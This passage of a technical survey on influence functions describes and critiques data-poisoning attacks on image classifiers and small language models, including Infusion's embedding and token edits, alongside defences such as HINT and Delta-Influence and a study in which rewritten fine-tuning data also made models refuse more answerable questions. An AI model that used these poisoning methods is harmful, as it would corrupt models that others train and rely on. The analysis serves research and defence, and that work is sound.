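A score of 1 means that every parameter that changed overall moved in the same direction both times. Computing the score, like running a retraining test, involves repeating training on shifted data. The score measures whether the response keeps its direction, but does not compare it with a prediction.

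Engstrom and colleagues measured this score for different versions of a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, shifting the pixels of 1,000 training images. Wider networks and networks with scaled-down outputs scored higher. Scores also rose when batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, came before the nonlinear operations instead of after them. The smoothest versions were almost as accurate as the best ones, and metagradients were much more effective at raising their validation loss than that of less smooth versions.

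The researchers also replaced max pooling with average pooling for their attack. Max pooling keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, so its gradient can change abruptly when a different value becomes the largest. The hinge loss of a support vector machine causes a similar problem for influence functions.

### Lowering overall accuracy

The attack used 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The attacker could change both the pixels and the labels of 1,000 of them (2.5%). The new images only had to have valid pixel values, so they did not have to resemble the originals.

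At each step, Engstrom and colleagues trained a new model from random starting parameters on reshuffled data. They computed the metagradient of the loss on a batch of validation images and moved the poisoned data in the direction of its sign. Test accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack, Gradient Cancelling, lowered it by less than one percentage point under the same limits.

An attacker normally cannot choose the victim's training routine, so the researchers also trained a standard network on the same poisoned data, without the smoothing changes that had made the metagradients useful. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a drop about four points smaller than with the smooth routine.

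Accuracy fell by 14 points, more than five times the percentage of the data that the attacker controlled. But the poisoned model still classified 78% of test images correctly, so the drop is little evidence of whether the attacker could change the prediction for a particular image. An attacker with one target can exploit a peculiarity of that image and leave other predictions almost unchanged, as in the dog-or-fish task. Lowering overall accuracy requires changes that affect many images the attacker has not seen.

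Engstrom and colleagues' claim that their goal is "strictly more challenging" than attacking specific test examples is doubtful, because success at one does not guarantee success at the other. The results also do not show that metagradients give better directions than influence functions, because Infusion edited a tenth as many images and targeted one prediction at a time.

### Noise that helps the model

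A defender can use perturbation influence in reverse. If shifting a training image in one direction raises the loss on trusted images, a small shift in the opposite direction should lower it. *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) uses this to train classifiers on data that may be poisoned.

Their method trains the network for a few epochs, then ranks the training images by the absolute size of their upweighting influence on the loss over 1,000 validation images. It selects the top half and adds what the researchers call "healthy noise" to them. At three points during training on CIFAR-10, it updates the noise $\delta$ on each selected image:

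$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\left[\delta - \gamma\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}(z, D_{\text{val}})\right].$$

The operation $\Pi$ limits the change to each pixel to 16 levels on the 0–255 intensity scale. The formula for perturbation influence here omits the factor $1/n$. HINT's step is proportional to the influence, so with 49,000 training images, the stated step size of 0.1 multiplies the correctly scaled gradient by 4,900.

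Van and colleagues first tested HINT against a mixture of four attacks designed to lower overall accuracy. The table gives the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a defence based on adversarial training for comparison.

| Share of training images poisoned | No defence | HINT | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 93.9% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| 20% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 91.0% |
| 60% | 83.5% | 91.9% | 90.0% |
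| 100% | 48.6% | 90.8% | 89.4% |

HINT barely reduces accuracy when the data are clean and improves it greatly when most of the data are poisoned. It outperforms adversarial training by only one to two points.

They then tested four attacks on individual predictions, including MetaPoison and the method from *Poison Frogs!*, with 1% of the training images poisoned. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 19 of 20 trials. They succeeded in 3 with HINT and 6 with the next best defence. Five trials per attack are too few to rank defences that perform similarly, but the improvement over no defence is clear.

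It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from the influence direction. With 60% of the images poisoned, accuracy stayed between 91.4% and 91.9% for noise limits from 8 to 64 levels. Adding noise to a quarter of the images worked about as well as adding it to all of them. The attacks changed CIFAR-10 images by at most 8 or 16 levels, so noise of a similar size might disrupt them whatever its direction. Van and colleagues did not compare HINT with random noise of the same size on the same images, the control that Rosser and colleagues used for Infusion.

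The formula's assumptions are also poorly met here, because HINT calculates its first noise after only a few epochs, when the network is still far from a minimum. Van and colleagues argue that choosing images requires only a reliable ranking, not accurate predictions of the loss. But this argument does not apply to the noise, whose direction depends on how influence varies from pixel to pixel.

### Tracing poisoned images

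Influence can also help undo a poisoning attack that has succeeded. In *Delta-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) start with one test image that a poisoned model misclassifies. They try to identify the training images responsible, so that retraining without them removes the attack.

Li and colleagues detect poisoned training images by measuring how each training image's influence changes when they alter the test image. They blur it, rotate it or change its colours, and pair it with a random label. Poisoned images consistently lose much of their influence in support of the original prediction, while clean images show no consistent pattern. The method flags a training image if this drop exceeds a threshold for nearly all the alterations. A more obvious approach, flagging the images whose upweighting influence most supports the wrong prediction, caught far too many clean images when used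 with EK-FAC.

The new label has a useful mathematical effect. Let $f_k$ be the network's score for class $k$. The usual loss for label $a$ is

$$L_a = -f_a + \log\sum_k e^{f_k}.$$

Changing the label from $a$ to $b$, with the image unchanged, gives

$$L_b - L_a = f_a - f_b.$$

The change in influence is therefore exactly the influence on the difference between two class scores, which avoids the problem that the loss flattens when predictions are confident.

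Changing only the label found nearly all the poisoned images in attacks that use a trigger, a pattern that makes the model misclassify any image containing it. But it also flagged many clean images. Changing the image as well reduced these false alarms. For one trigger attack on the CIFAR-100 data set, the share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 3% to 37%.

Li and colleagues tested three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. One used a small patch as a trigger, and another used a faint pattern across the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, subtly changes correctly labelled images so that a model trained on them misclassifies a chosen test image. When the model was retrained without the flagged images, the attack's success rate was below 5% for all six combinations of attack and dataset. The next best methods, including EK-FAC alone, achieved this for three.

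Even so, most of the flagged images were clean. In the CIFAR-10 attack with the faint pattern, the method found all 500 poisoned images but flagged about 3,800 in total. EK-FAC alone flagged about 17,000, a third of the training set. Removing a few thousand clean images from 50,000 barely affects accuracy, so the method is a workable way to repair a model. But a flag on a particular image would be poor evidence against whoever supplied it.

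Knowing more misclassified test images makes the method more precise. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the researchers poisoned 10% of the training images with a patch. The share of flagged images that were poisoned rose from 49% with one known test image to 67% with five, and adding five more made almost no difference.

On CIFAR-10, the method found only 19% of the images poisoned by Witches' Brew, yet retraining without the flagged images reduced the attack's success rate to 0%. When Li and colleagues instead removed the other 81%, the attack still succeeded every time. They conclude that a few poisoned images cause nearly all of the effect.

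However, the first test removed about 2,800 clean images along with fewer than 100 poisoned ones, while the second removed only poisoned images. The flagged clean images may also have supported the wrong prediction, so removing them could have contributed to the repair. One could separate the two explanations by removing only the poisoned images that the method found.

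## Patient records: features and labels that take only fixed values

A diagnosis in a patient record is either present or absent, so it cannot be changed slightly, as a pixel's brightness can. Koh and Liang nevertheless applied perturbation influence to patient records to trace why a model made mistakes on children. They trained a logistic regression on 20,000 diabetic patients from more than 100 US hospitals to predict which patients would be readmitted within 30 days. Each record had 127 features, including age group, length of stay and test results.

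The data originally contained 24 children under ten, three of whom were readmitted. Koh and Liang deleted 20 children who were not readmitted, which left four, including the three who were. The model trained on the reduced data misclassified many children in the test set.

Upweighting influence revealed the cause. For a randomly chosen child whose outcome the model predicted wrongly, each of the four training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who was not readmitted helped the prediction, and the other three hurt it. Perturbation influence on these four records then identified the "child" indicator as a major reason for their influence. The model's coefficients did not reveal this, since 14 other features had larger coefficients than that indicator.

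Koh and Liang introduced this fault deliberately and describe the result for one child in the test set, so the case does not show how often the method would find a fault nobody knew about.

### What a derivative means for a yes-or-no feature

The "child" indicator is 1 for a child and 0 for everyone else. Logistic regression can also take 0.98 as an input, so the derivative exists, but no patient has that value. Perturbation influence ranks such features by how sensitive the test loss is to each one, but it does not describe an edit that anyone could make.

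A rough estimate of a real edit's effect on the test loss is the derivative times the change the feature allows, which is $-1$ if the feature is now 1 and $+1$ if it is now 0. If the derivative is positive and the feature is already 1, the only possible edit is predicted to lower the test loss, so an attacker who wants to raise it would not edit that feature, however high it ranks. If the record has a separate indicator for each age group, switching off "child" also means switching on another group, so the estimate is the new group's derivative minus the derivative for "child". A derivative per day in hospital can't be compared with one for an indicator until someone decides how many days the entry could change by.

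A feature with a large derivative also may not explain a record's upweighting influence. In logistic regression, that influence is proportional to $x \cdot s_{\text{test}}$, so a feature with the value 0 contributes nothing to it. The derivative for that feature can still be large, because switching the feature on would add a new term. Koh and Liang's reading of the "child" indicator is reasonable because the indicator equals 1 in all four records.

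### Large jumps in the four-point classifier

Koh and Liang write that the replacement estimate "holds for arbitrary" shifts, so it should suit yes-or-no features better than a derivative does. *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) repeats the claim but adds the necessary condition that the weight moved from the original record to the edited one must approach zero. However, a real edit moves the record's whole weight.

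The table shows the difference for the four-point classifier, giving the slope and the decision boundary after the training point at 1 moves to 2 or to 9.

| New position | Quantity | Gradient estimate | Replacement estimate | Exact refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Slope $w$ | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.549 |
| 2 | Boundary | 0.259 | 0.288 | 0.25 |
| 9 | Slope $w$ | 0.44 | $-3.4$ | 0.189 |
| 9 | Boundary | 2.73 | $-0.35$ | 2 |

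For the move to 2, both estimates of the slope are within about 6% of the correct value. For the move to 9, the replacement estimate predicts a negative slope, so the classifier would assign large inputs to the wrong class. The gradient estimate is better here only because it leaves out the $d^2$ term that makes the replacement estimate negative.

The old line gives the input 9 a score of 5.4, which is 4.4 above its label. This large error is multiplied by the large input, so the new point pushes the slope down strongly. But the new point also makes the loss much more sensitive to changes in the slope. The average squared input rises from 2.5 to 22.5, so a small fall in the slope removes most of the error. Both estimates keep the old Hessian, so they don't account for this increased sensitivity.

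Statisticians describe this in terms of leverage, which measures how far a point's position lets it determine the fit. Write $u = (x, 1)$ for a point's input with a 1 added for the offset, and let

$$h = \frac{1}{n}\,u^\top H^{-1} u.$$

If a new point joins the data with weight $1/n$, the influence formula for least squares overestimates the change in the parameters by a factor of exactly $1 + h$. When a point at 9 joins the original four, $h$ is 8.35, so the predicted change is 9.35 times the true one. When a point is removed, the true change is the predicted change divided by $1 - h$. For a point at the original position, 1, $h$ is 0.35, so the formula predicts 65% of the effect of removal.

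The remedy is to use the Hessian of the edited data. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (Lyu, Jang and colleagues, 2023) defines its update this way to approximate a finite edit. The resulting update is called a Newton step. In the four-point example it gives the exact slope of 0.189, because squared loss is quadratic and one Newton step reaches its minimum. For other losses the step is approximate but often much more accurate than the plain estimate. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) notes that Pregibon found in 1981 that the step was remarkably accurate for removing single points from logistic regressions.

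A Newton step normally needs a new matrix inverse for every edit. But in models like logistic regression, each record adds a rank-one term to the Hessian, so the Sherman-Morrison formula can update the old inverse with little computation. *Rescaled Influence Functions* uses this to correct the effect of each removed point separately, then sums the corrected effects for a group.

### Rare features have high leverage

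A yes-or-no feature cannot take an extreme value such as 9, but a record can still have high leverage if few other records share one of its feature values, as with the four children. Consider a simplified, unpenalised logistic regression whose only feature is the "child" indicator, and suppose that half of the adults were readmitted. The model gives every child a readmission probability of 75%, the rate among the four training children. If it had been trained on all 24 children, that probability would have been 12.5%.

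Now suppose someone recodes one child as an adult. The table compares the estimates of the new probability for a child with exact refitting.

| Child recoded as an adult | Gradient estimate | Replacement estimate | Newton step | Exact refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the three readmitted | 73.9% | 68.2% | 65.8% | 66.7% |
| The one not readmitted | 91.5% | 89.1% | 91.9% | 100% |

In the first row, the gradient estimate misses most of the change because it multiplies the slope at 1 by a full step to 0, although the slope changes a great deal along the way. The replacement estimate and the Newton step are both close. In the second row, every estimate underestimates the change, because all three remaining children were readmitted and the exact fit pushes their probability towards 100%. A penalty on the weights would keep that probability below 100%.

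These errors barely depend on the number of adults. With 20,000 patients, each record has a tiny weight in the training loss, but the four children supply all the curvature in the direction that separates children from adults, so recoding one of them removes a quarter of it. A linear estimate is therefore likely to be least reliable for the records that rank as most influential for an unusual patient.

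### Randomising many records at once

*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues, 2021) uses the replacement formula to update a trained model when an edit affects a whole group of records, for example, when a lender wants to replace race or gender with neutral values in a credit-scoring data set. For strongly convex losses, the paper bounds the distance between the updated model and a retrained one, and its method adds noise during training to mask the remaining difference. The paper gives no such guarantee for neural networks.

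Carey, Van and Wu (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Utility Loss*, tested estimates for random edits. In local differential privacy, each person's data are randomised before an organisation collects them, so nobody can be sure that a recorded value is true. Under a method called randomised response, a value with $C$ possible settings stays the same with probability

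$$\frac{e^{\beta}}{C - 1 + e^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ is the privacy parameter. A yes-or-no answer survives 73% of the time at $\beta = 1$ and about half the time when $\beta$ is near zero. More privacy usually means a less accurate model, and an organisation would like to know how much accuracy it will lose before it chooses $\beta$.

Carey and colleagues computed the replacement estimate for the values that each record could take, weighted the results by their probability and added them up. They compared the total with retraining on randomised data for 30 values of $\beta$. In one data set, Adult, which contains 44,355 census records and is used to predict income, they randomised the labels of 1% to 30% of the training records of one gender.

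With 1% of the group randomised, the estimated change in test loss was off by 0.0005 on average, and its rank correlation with the measured change was 0.42. With 30%, the average error was 0.029 but the correlation was 0.99. The error at 1% was small mostly because the loss changed so little. A larger group moves more weight, which makes the linear estimate less accurate, but it also produces a larger effect that is easier to distinguish from the randomness of the edits and of training.

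The same caution applies to the results with noise correction, a training method that compensates for randomised labels. Noise correction cut the average error for Adult by about 93% at one group size, but the rank correlation fell below 0.4 at every group size. The correction had removed most of the effect that the estimate was supposed to predict.

They also compared features with labels, using survey records on public health insurance and randomising 75% of the group. The rank correlation was 0.80 for two features, 0.99 for labels and 0.86 for both together. The average error was 0.0009 for features and 0.047 for labels, but this doesn't show that feature changes are easier to predict, because the errors are comparable only if the effects are of similar size.

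The printed formula for several features also appears to overcount. It gives each alternative record the total probability that any change occurs, when the alternatives should share that probability. Two yes-or-no features produce three alternatives, so the total weight is three times too large. This inflates the estimates but affects their ranking much less.

The clearest advantage of using influence is speed. Testing 30 values of $\beta$ for ten group sizes took about 6 seconds with influence and 950 seconds with retraining. When the estimates rank the settings well but misjudge the size of the effect, Carey and colleagues suggest retraining for a few settings and fitting a line that predicts the actual changes from the estimates.

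### Changing a label

Labels also take only fixed values, but the math for changing one is simpler. For squared loss, the Hessian does not depend on the labels and the training gradient is linear in them, so the replacement estimate is exact. If the label of the training point at 1 in the four-point classifier changes from 1 to $-1$, the estimate and refitting both give $w = 0.4$ and $b = -0.5$.

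The Hessian of logistic regression does not contain the labels either. Flipping a label $y$ changes the training gradient by exactly $yx$, however well the model fits the record, so the predicted change in the parameters is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\,y\,H^{-1}x.$$

Removing the record gives the same expression multiplied by $\sigma(-m)$, the probability of the wrong label. Relabelling therefore moves the parameters in the same direction as removal but further. For a record with $m = 3$, the predicted effect of relabelling is 21 times that of removal. A record that the model fits well may have almost no effect if removed but a substantial effect if mislabelled.

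The estimate is not exact here because the curvature changes with the fitted probabilities. In the simplified model of the four children, relabelling one readmitted child as not readmitted lowers the fitted probability from 75% to 50%, whereas the estimate gives 44%.

Kong and colleagues use this calculation to repair training data. They compute each training point's influence on the loss over a trusted validation set, relabel the points that appear harmful and retrain. They prove that relabelling all the harmful points lowers the test loss more than discarding them, but the proof assumes that each change is infinitesimal and that the points' effects are independent. The proof therefore compares two linear predictions and does not guarantee the result of retraining.

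Their experiments show that relabelling harmful points works well when there are many errors to correct, but soon introduces errors into clean data. With logistic regression on a breast cancer data set, discarding harmful points reduced the test loss from 0.091 to 0.073, and relabelling them reduced it to 0.065. On a diabetes data set, discarding reduced the loss from 0.517 to 0.508, and relabelling reduced it to 0.492. On 11,684 correctly labelled images of two digits, relabelling 71 points reduced the loss from 0.0245 to 0.0207, but relabelling 530 raised it to 0.0903. When a fifth of the labels were wrong, relabelling about 1,700 points reduced the loss from 0.257 to 0.032.

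A more cautious use is to choose which labels a person should check. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels of 4,147 training emails, then ranked each email by its influence on its own loss. Checking the emails in this order repaired the data faster than checking them in order of training loss, highest first. The evidence is weaker in medicine. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding over 90% of the wrong labels in MNIST with fewer than 1% false alarms, but the scores of correct and incorrect labels overlapped much more on CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset. The paper suggests limited training data, a more complex model and a Hessian restricted to the last layer as likely causes.

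### Scoring edits and checking them by retraining

For discrete data, the safest use of these estimates is to shortlist edits for retraining. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) did this for labels. It adapted Yang, Jain and Wallace's removal method to look for a small set of training labels whose reversal should flip one test prediction.

On 21,120 loan records, the method found a set of labels to change for 61% of test cases, and retraining flipped the prediction in 80% of those. On the text data sets, when the method found a set, retraining flipped the prediction in 51% of cases for essay grades and up to 87% for hate speech. These results contradict the paper's claim that relabelling under 2% of the data can "always" flip a prediction. They do support the formula's implication that relabelling is more powerful than removal, since the average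 set for the loans contained 67 labels, compared with 440 records for the better of two removal methods.

The sets can also reveal a group problem like the one among the four children. Yang, Xu and Yu gave each loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and falsely labelled 90% of the creditworthy applicants with tag X as defaulters. On average, the falsely labelled group made up 60% of the records in the set for misclassified applicants with tag X, compared with 23% for those with tag Y.

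The same approach works for features. If a record $(x, y)$ becomes $(x', y')$ in a logistic regression, the predicted change in test loss is

$$\frac{1}{n}\Big[\,y'\sigma(-m')\,(x' \cdot s_{\text{test}}) - y\,\sigma(-m)\,(x \cdot s_{\text{test}})\Big],$$

where $m' = y'(\theta \cdot x')$. Flipping one feature changes each dot product by a single term, so a computer can score all 2.5 million single-feature edits to 20,000 records with 127 yes-or-no features in very little time. A practical procedure would be:

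1. List the edits that produce a possible record, for example with exactly one age group switched on.
2. Score each edit with the formula. If the aim is to flip a prediction, use the change in the test score in place of the loss.
3. Rescore the top candidates with the Hessian of the edited data, especially those that involve rare features.
4. Retrain on the best few, and on some edits chosen at random, then compare the predicted and measured changes.

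The random edits help show whether the ranking missed anything important. If the loss is strictly convex, one accurate refit per edit is enough.

Combinations of edits need to be scored again, particularly when the records share a rare feature. In the simplified model, recoding two of the readmitted children as adults leaves two children, one of whom was readmitted, so the fitted probability is 50%. Adding the two separate replacement estimates gives 61%. Refitting after the first edit and then scoring the second gives 55%.

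## Text: directions in a space of discrete tokens

A language model is also a classifier. It takes text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and predicts the next one. Each token in its vocabulary is a class, so the decision boundary is the set of inputs for which the two most likely next tokens have equal scores.

The model converts each input token into an embedding, a list of numbers that it learns during training. These numbers can vary continuously, so perturbation influence is defined for text too. However, it gives a direction in embedding space, where only isolated points correspond to tokens.

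### Why the gradient rarely points to another word

Let $G$ be the perturbation influence for the embedding $e$ at one position in a training text, and let $e_v$ be the embedding of another token $v$. The gradient estimate for swapping one token for the other is

$$G \cdot (e_v - e).$$

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, the word in the text is "good" with embedding $(1, 0)$, and $G$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. The table gives the scores of three possible replacements.

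| Replacement | Embedding | Distance from "good" | Predicted rise in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | $(1.2, -0.1)$ | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| fine | $(0.7, 0.2)$ | 0.36 | $-0.02$ |
| hive | $(-1, 2)$ | 2.83 | 0.40 |

A step of length 0.2 along $G$ leads to $(1.12, 0.16)$, where there is no word. The nearest word is still "good", so rounding to it undoes the edit, just as saving an ordinary image file would undo Koh and Liang's changes to pixels. "Hive" has the best score, mainly because it is far away and the predicted rise grows with distance. But the linear estimate is least reliable for long jumps.

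Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, which makes the mismatch worse. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and 512-dimensional embeddings, if the directions from one token to all the others were random, the best-aligned one would typically be about 79 degrees from $G$. Nearly all of the movement would then be at right angles to the gradient. Trained embeddings are not random, since related words tend to cluster, but most of the space between them is still empty.

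Swapping a token in a language model's training text also changes a label, an effect that $G$ leaves out. Each token is both an input to the predictions that follow it and the correct answer for the prediction just before it. Shifting the token's embedding changes only the input.

### Three ways to edit text

The simplest response is to stay in embedding space, where the attacker adds the shift $\delta$ to the embeddings of a training text and the model trains on the shifted vectors. This needs no rounding, so it is the closest equivalent to changing pixels. But no written text produces those vectors, so the attacker would need access to the training program.

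A second method replaces each token with a probability distribution over the vocabulary. If token $v$ has weight $p_v$, the model receives the mixture $\sum_v p_v e_v$, and the derivative of the predicted effect with respect to $p_v$ is $G \cdot e_v$. The attacker starts with all the weight on the original token, shifts some to tokens with high derivatives, and adjusts the weights after each step so that none is negative and they add up to 1. At the end, the attacker forms the new text from the token with the largest weight at each position.

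Rounding can change the effect considerably. If a replacement token has a weight of 0.45 and the original has 0.55, rounding restores the original. If the weights are swapped, rounding makes the full replacement. In both cases, the model trains on a different input from the one used in the calculation.

The third method scores whole replacements with the replacement estimate, as for yes-or-no features in patient records. It compares the training gradients of two real texts, so it needs no rounding, and it can include the change of label. However, a story of 190 tokens has about 9.5 million possible single-token swaps with this vocabulary, and each needs its own training gradient, so an attacker has to shortlist candidates first, for example by allowing only synonyms.

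### Tracing a prediction to words in the training data

*Pair the Dots* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) was an early attempt to score whole replacements. It aimed to find which words in which training examples make a model attend to a particular word in a test example.

Their method first computes the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each test word's embedding. The word's saliency score is the sum of the gradient's components. This score is crude because positive and negative components can cancel even when the prediction is very sensitive to the word.

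Next, the method computes each training example's influence on the saliency of the chosen test word, using the upweighting formula with saliency in place of the test loss. It then replaces each word in a training example with an unknown-word token and measures how much the example's influence changes, which shows which words are responsible for that influence.

Meng and colleagues illustrated this on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of phrases and sentences from film reviews labelled by sentiment. For the test sentence "i loved it!", the most salient word was "loved", and the method traced it mainly to positive training sentences containing "love" or "loved". One of their two models, a TreeLSTM, also relied on a training sentence about a "love story", where the word has a different sense, but the other, BERT, did not. A model also wrongly classified as positive a sentence that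 began with "the best way to hope for any chance of enjoying this film". The method traced the error to training sentences that used "best" as praise.

They then used the same scores to attack BERT on two tasks. One was labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The other was sorting AG News articles into four topics, with 120,000 for training and 7,600 for testing. For each test example, the attack replaced words in training examples with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet, such as "flawless" for "perfect", to draw the model's attention away from the salient word. As printed, the selection formula picks the synonym that raises the word's saliency most, which is the opposite of the stated aim and probably a sign error.

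The table gives the test accuracy after retraining.

| Training examples edited per test example | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2% | 94.4% |
| 1 | 68.1% | 76.8% |
| 2 | 52.0% | 63.3% |
| 6 | 19.7% | 36.2% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 18.4% |
| 20 | 0.0% | 6.9% |

The attack was larger than the numbers in the first column suggest, because Meng and colleagues collected the edits for all the test examples before retraining. If they used the full IMDB test set, one edit per test review adds up to 25,000 edits, as many as there are training reviews, and 20 per review adds up to 500,000.

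The lowest IMDB figures are also hard to believe. A model that has learned nothing about sentiment would get about half of the reviews right. A model that gets every review wrong would have to have learned the opposite of its training labels, but the attack left those labels unchanged and only replaced words with synonyms. Meng and colleagues did not test random synonyms or compare predicted changes with measured ones, so the results do not show how much of the damage came from influence.

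Their more modest attempt to repair the model is easier to accept. They generated edited training examples to correct the model's validation errors and added these to the training set. Four new examples per error raised test accuracy by about one percentage point. With more than eight, the model overfitted the validation data and test accuracy dropped sharply.

### Embedding shifts on Caesar ciphers

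Rosser and colleagues, whose Infusion attack changed a target class's probability in every run on images, also tried it on language models. They first tested the first method, shifting embeddings, on a task with a simple structure, the Caesar cipher. This cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so a shift of 1 turns "abba" into "bccb". They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on 30,000 examples, each containing a shift, a text and its encrypted version.

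The attacker aimed to make the model use a different shift from the one in the prompt. For each pair of prompted and target shifts, Rosser and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of the 100 most influential training examples and repeated the last of ten training epochs. Those 100 examples are 0.33% of the training set, although the paper gives 0.03%.

In one run with a 29-letter alphabet, the prompt called for a shift of 16 and the attacker wanted 9. The shift of 9 gained the most of any wrong shift. Its log-probability rose by 2.24 relative to that of the correct shift, so its odds relative to the correct shift grew about ninefold. The model remained confident in the correct answer. A ninefold increase can leave a wrong answer very unlikely; for example, it would raise odds of one in a million to only about one in 100,000.

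Rosser and colleagues ran the attack on all 1,517 pairs of shifts for alphabets of 26 and 29 letters. With 26 letters, the attack was more successful when the difference between the two shifts was even. With 29 letters, it was less successful, and the results varied less from pair to pair.

They attribute this to how transformers often learn such arithmetic. The model represents letters as positions on circles, using waves that repeat a whole number of times over the alphabet. In a 26-letter alphabet, a wave that repeats 13 times only distinguishes odd positions from even ones. Shifts that differ by an even number produce the same result in this part of the model, so it already gives the target shift some support. In a 29-letter alphabet, every wave distinguishes all the shifts because 29 is prime.

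Rosser and colleagues conclude that Infusion mainly amplifies patterns the model has already learned. The results fit this explanation, but they tested only one prime and one composite alphabet, which also differ in size. They would need to test more of both to show that common factors cause the difference.

### Token relaxation on TinyStories

The second experiment required edits that someone could write down. Rosser and colleagues trained GPT-Neo-8M, a language model with about 8 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of 2.12 million short stories. They chose pairs from ten animal words and tried to make the model predict one, such as "cat", where the correct next word was another, such as "bee". The quantity to increase was

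$$\sum_t \Big[\log p_\theta(\text{cat} \mid x_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(\text{bee} \mid x_{<t})\Big],$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$ and the sum covers the positions where "bee" is correct. Each bracket equals the difference between the model's scores for the two words, so confident predictions do not flatten it.

For each pair, Rosser and colleagues edited the 100 stories with the most negative influence. They relaxed each token to a probability distribution over tokens and took 30 gradient steps, limiting how widely the probability could spread so that each distribution stayed closer to a single token. They then rounded each distribution to its most probable token. This changed about 19 tokens in each story, or 10% of its length. Finally, they repeated the last 1,000 training steps with the edited stories.

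The measured quantity rose in most of the 90 experiments with two different animals. The target animal's probability also rose significantly more than those of the eight animals that were neither the target nor the correct answer, so the effect was at least partly specific to the target. But on average the target overtook the correct word at only 0.1% of positions.

Some of the edits involved related words, and Rosser and colleagues describe these edits as interpretable. In their example story, the attack was meant to make "cat" more likely than "bee", but it removed "cat" and inserted "bee" and "hive". Someone editing by hand would probably do the reverse, and it is unclear why this edit should help. Changing a tenth of a story's words is also much easier to notice than changing pixels by a few levels.

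### Why the effect was weaker than on images

The text experiments differed from the image experiment in several ways at once.

| | CIFAR-10 | Caesar ciphers | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 45,000 | 30,000 | 2.12 million |
| Share edited | 0.22% | 0.33% | 0.005% of all stories, 0.16% of those in the repeated steps |
| Type of edit | Pixel values | Embeddings | Tokens, after rounding |
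| Retraining | Last of 10 epochs | Last of 10 epochs | Last 1,000 of about 300,000 steps |
| Effect on predictions | Target was the top class in 37.4% of runs, up from 10% | Confident predictions barely moved | Target overtook the correct word at 0.1% of positions |

Rosser and colleagues attribute the weaker results on language to accumulated errors in EK-FAC and to the difficulty of optimising discrete tokens. They also point to the larger scale and the smaller share of edited data in the TinyStories experiments.

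The experiments do not separate these causes. The ciphers involved no rounding and a larger share of edited data than the images, so neither rounding nor a small share of edited data can explain why confident predictions were hard to change there. But the cipher results are weak evidence about how much rounding mattered on TinyStories, because a cipher has only one correct answer, which the model can learn with near certainty, while many words can plausibly continue a story.

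Retraining the TinyStories model on the unrounded mixtures would isolate the loss caused by rounding. Editing more stories while keeping everything else fixed would show the effect of the share of stories edited. Retraining on the same edits would test the influence estimates.

### Rewriting whole responses

Another option is to use gradients only to choose the training examples, or not at all, and to write the new text by other means. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) tried to alter a model's written reasoning so that a rival who trained a smaller model on it would benefit less. They ruled out methods that need an inverse Hessian as infeasible for large language models. They developed gradient-based edits of embeddings, but considered rewriting by a second language model more practical. When they optimised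 the rewriting instruction, the smaller model's accuracy fell by up to 61.3%, while the original model's answers stayed about as accurate or improved.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (September 2026) combines influence with rewriting. It concerns fine-tuning, the stage in which a language model learns from pairs of instructions and responses. It studies abstention, which means declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer, such as one based on a false premise.

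The researchers measured how likely a model was to give an abstaining response to each of 300 such questions, then used EK-FAC to estimate how each of 64,000 training examples influenced this likelihood. They selected the 1,600 examples (2.5%) with the most positive influence, which they called "supposedly helpful", and the 1,600 with the most negative influence, which they called "supposedly harmful". They changed these examples in three ways:

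- deleting them
- doubling their weight
- keeping the instruction but replacing the response, either with a refusal to encourage abstention or with a compliant reply to discourage it

For each change, the researchers retrained from the same base model with the examples in the same order. The table shows how often each model abstained on unanswerable questions after the researchers rewrote responses as refusals.

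| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Supposedly helpful examples rewritten | Supposedly harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

In all four models, rewriting influential examples increased abstention more than rewriting random ones. Replacing the responses with compliant replies reduced abstention. The models also refused more answerable questions after training on refusals. When supposedly harmful examples were rewritten for OLMo2-7B, the share of its abstentions that were correct fell from 77.0% to 67.7%. But the gains were largest for the types of question used to compute influence, so the models had not simply learned to refuse everything.

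Deleting the same examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Neither changing the weight by other amounts nor selecting more examples produced a consistent pattern. But the effect of rewriting generally grew with the number of examples.

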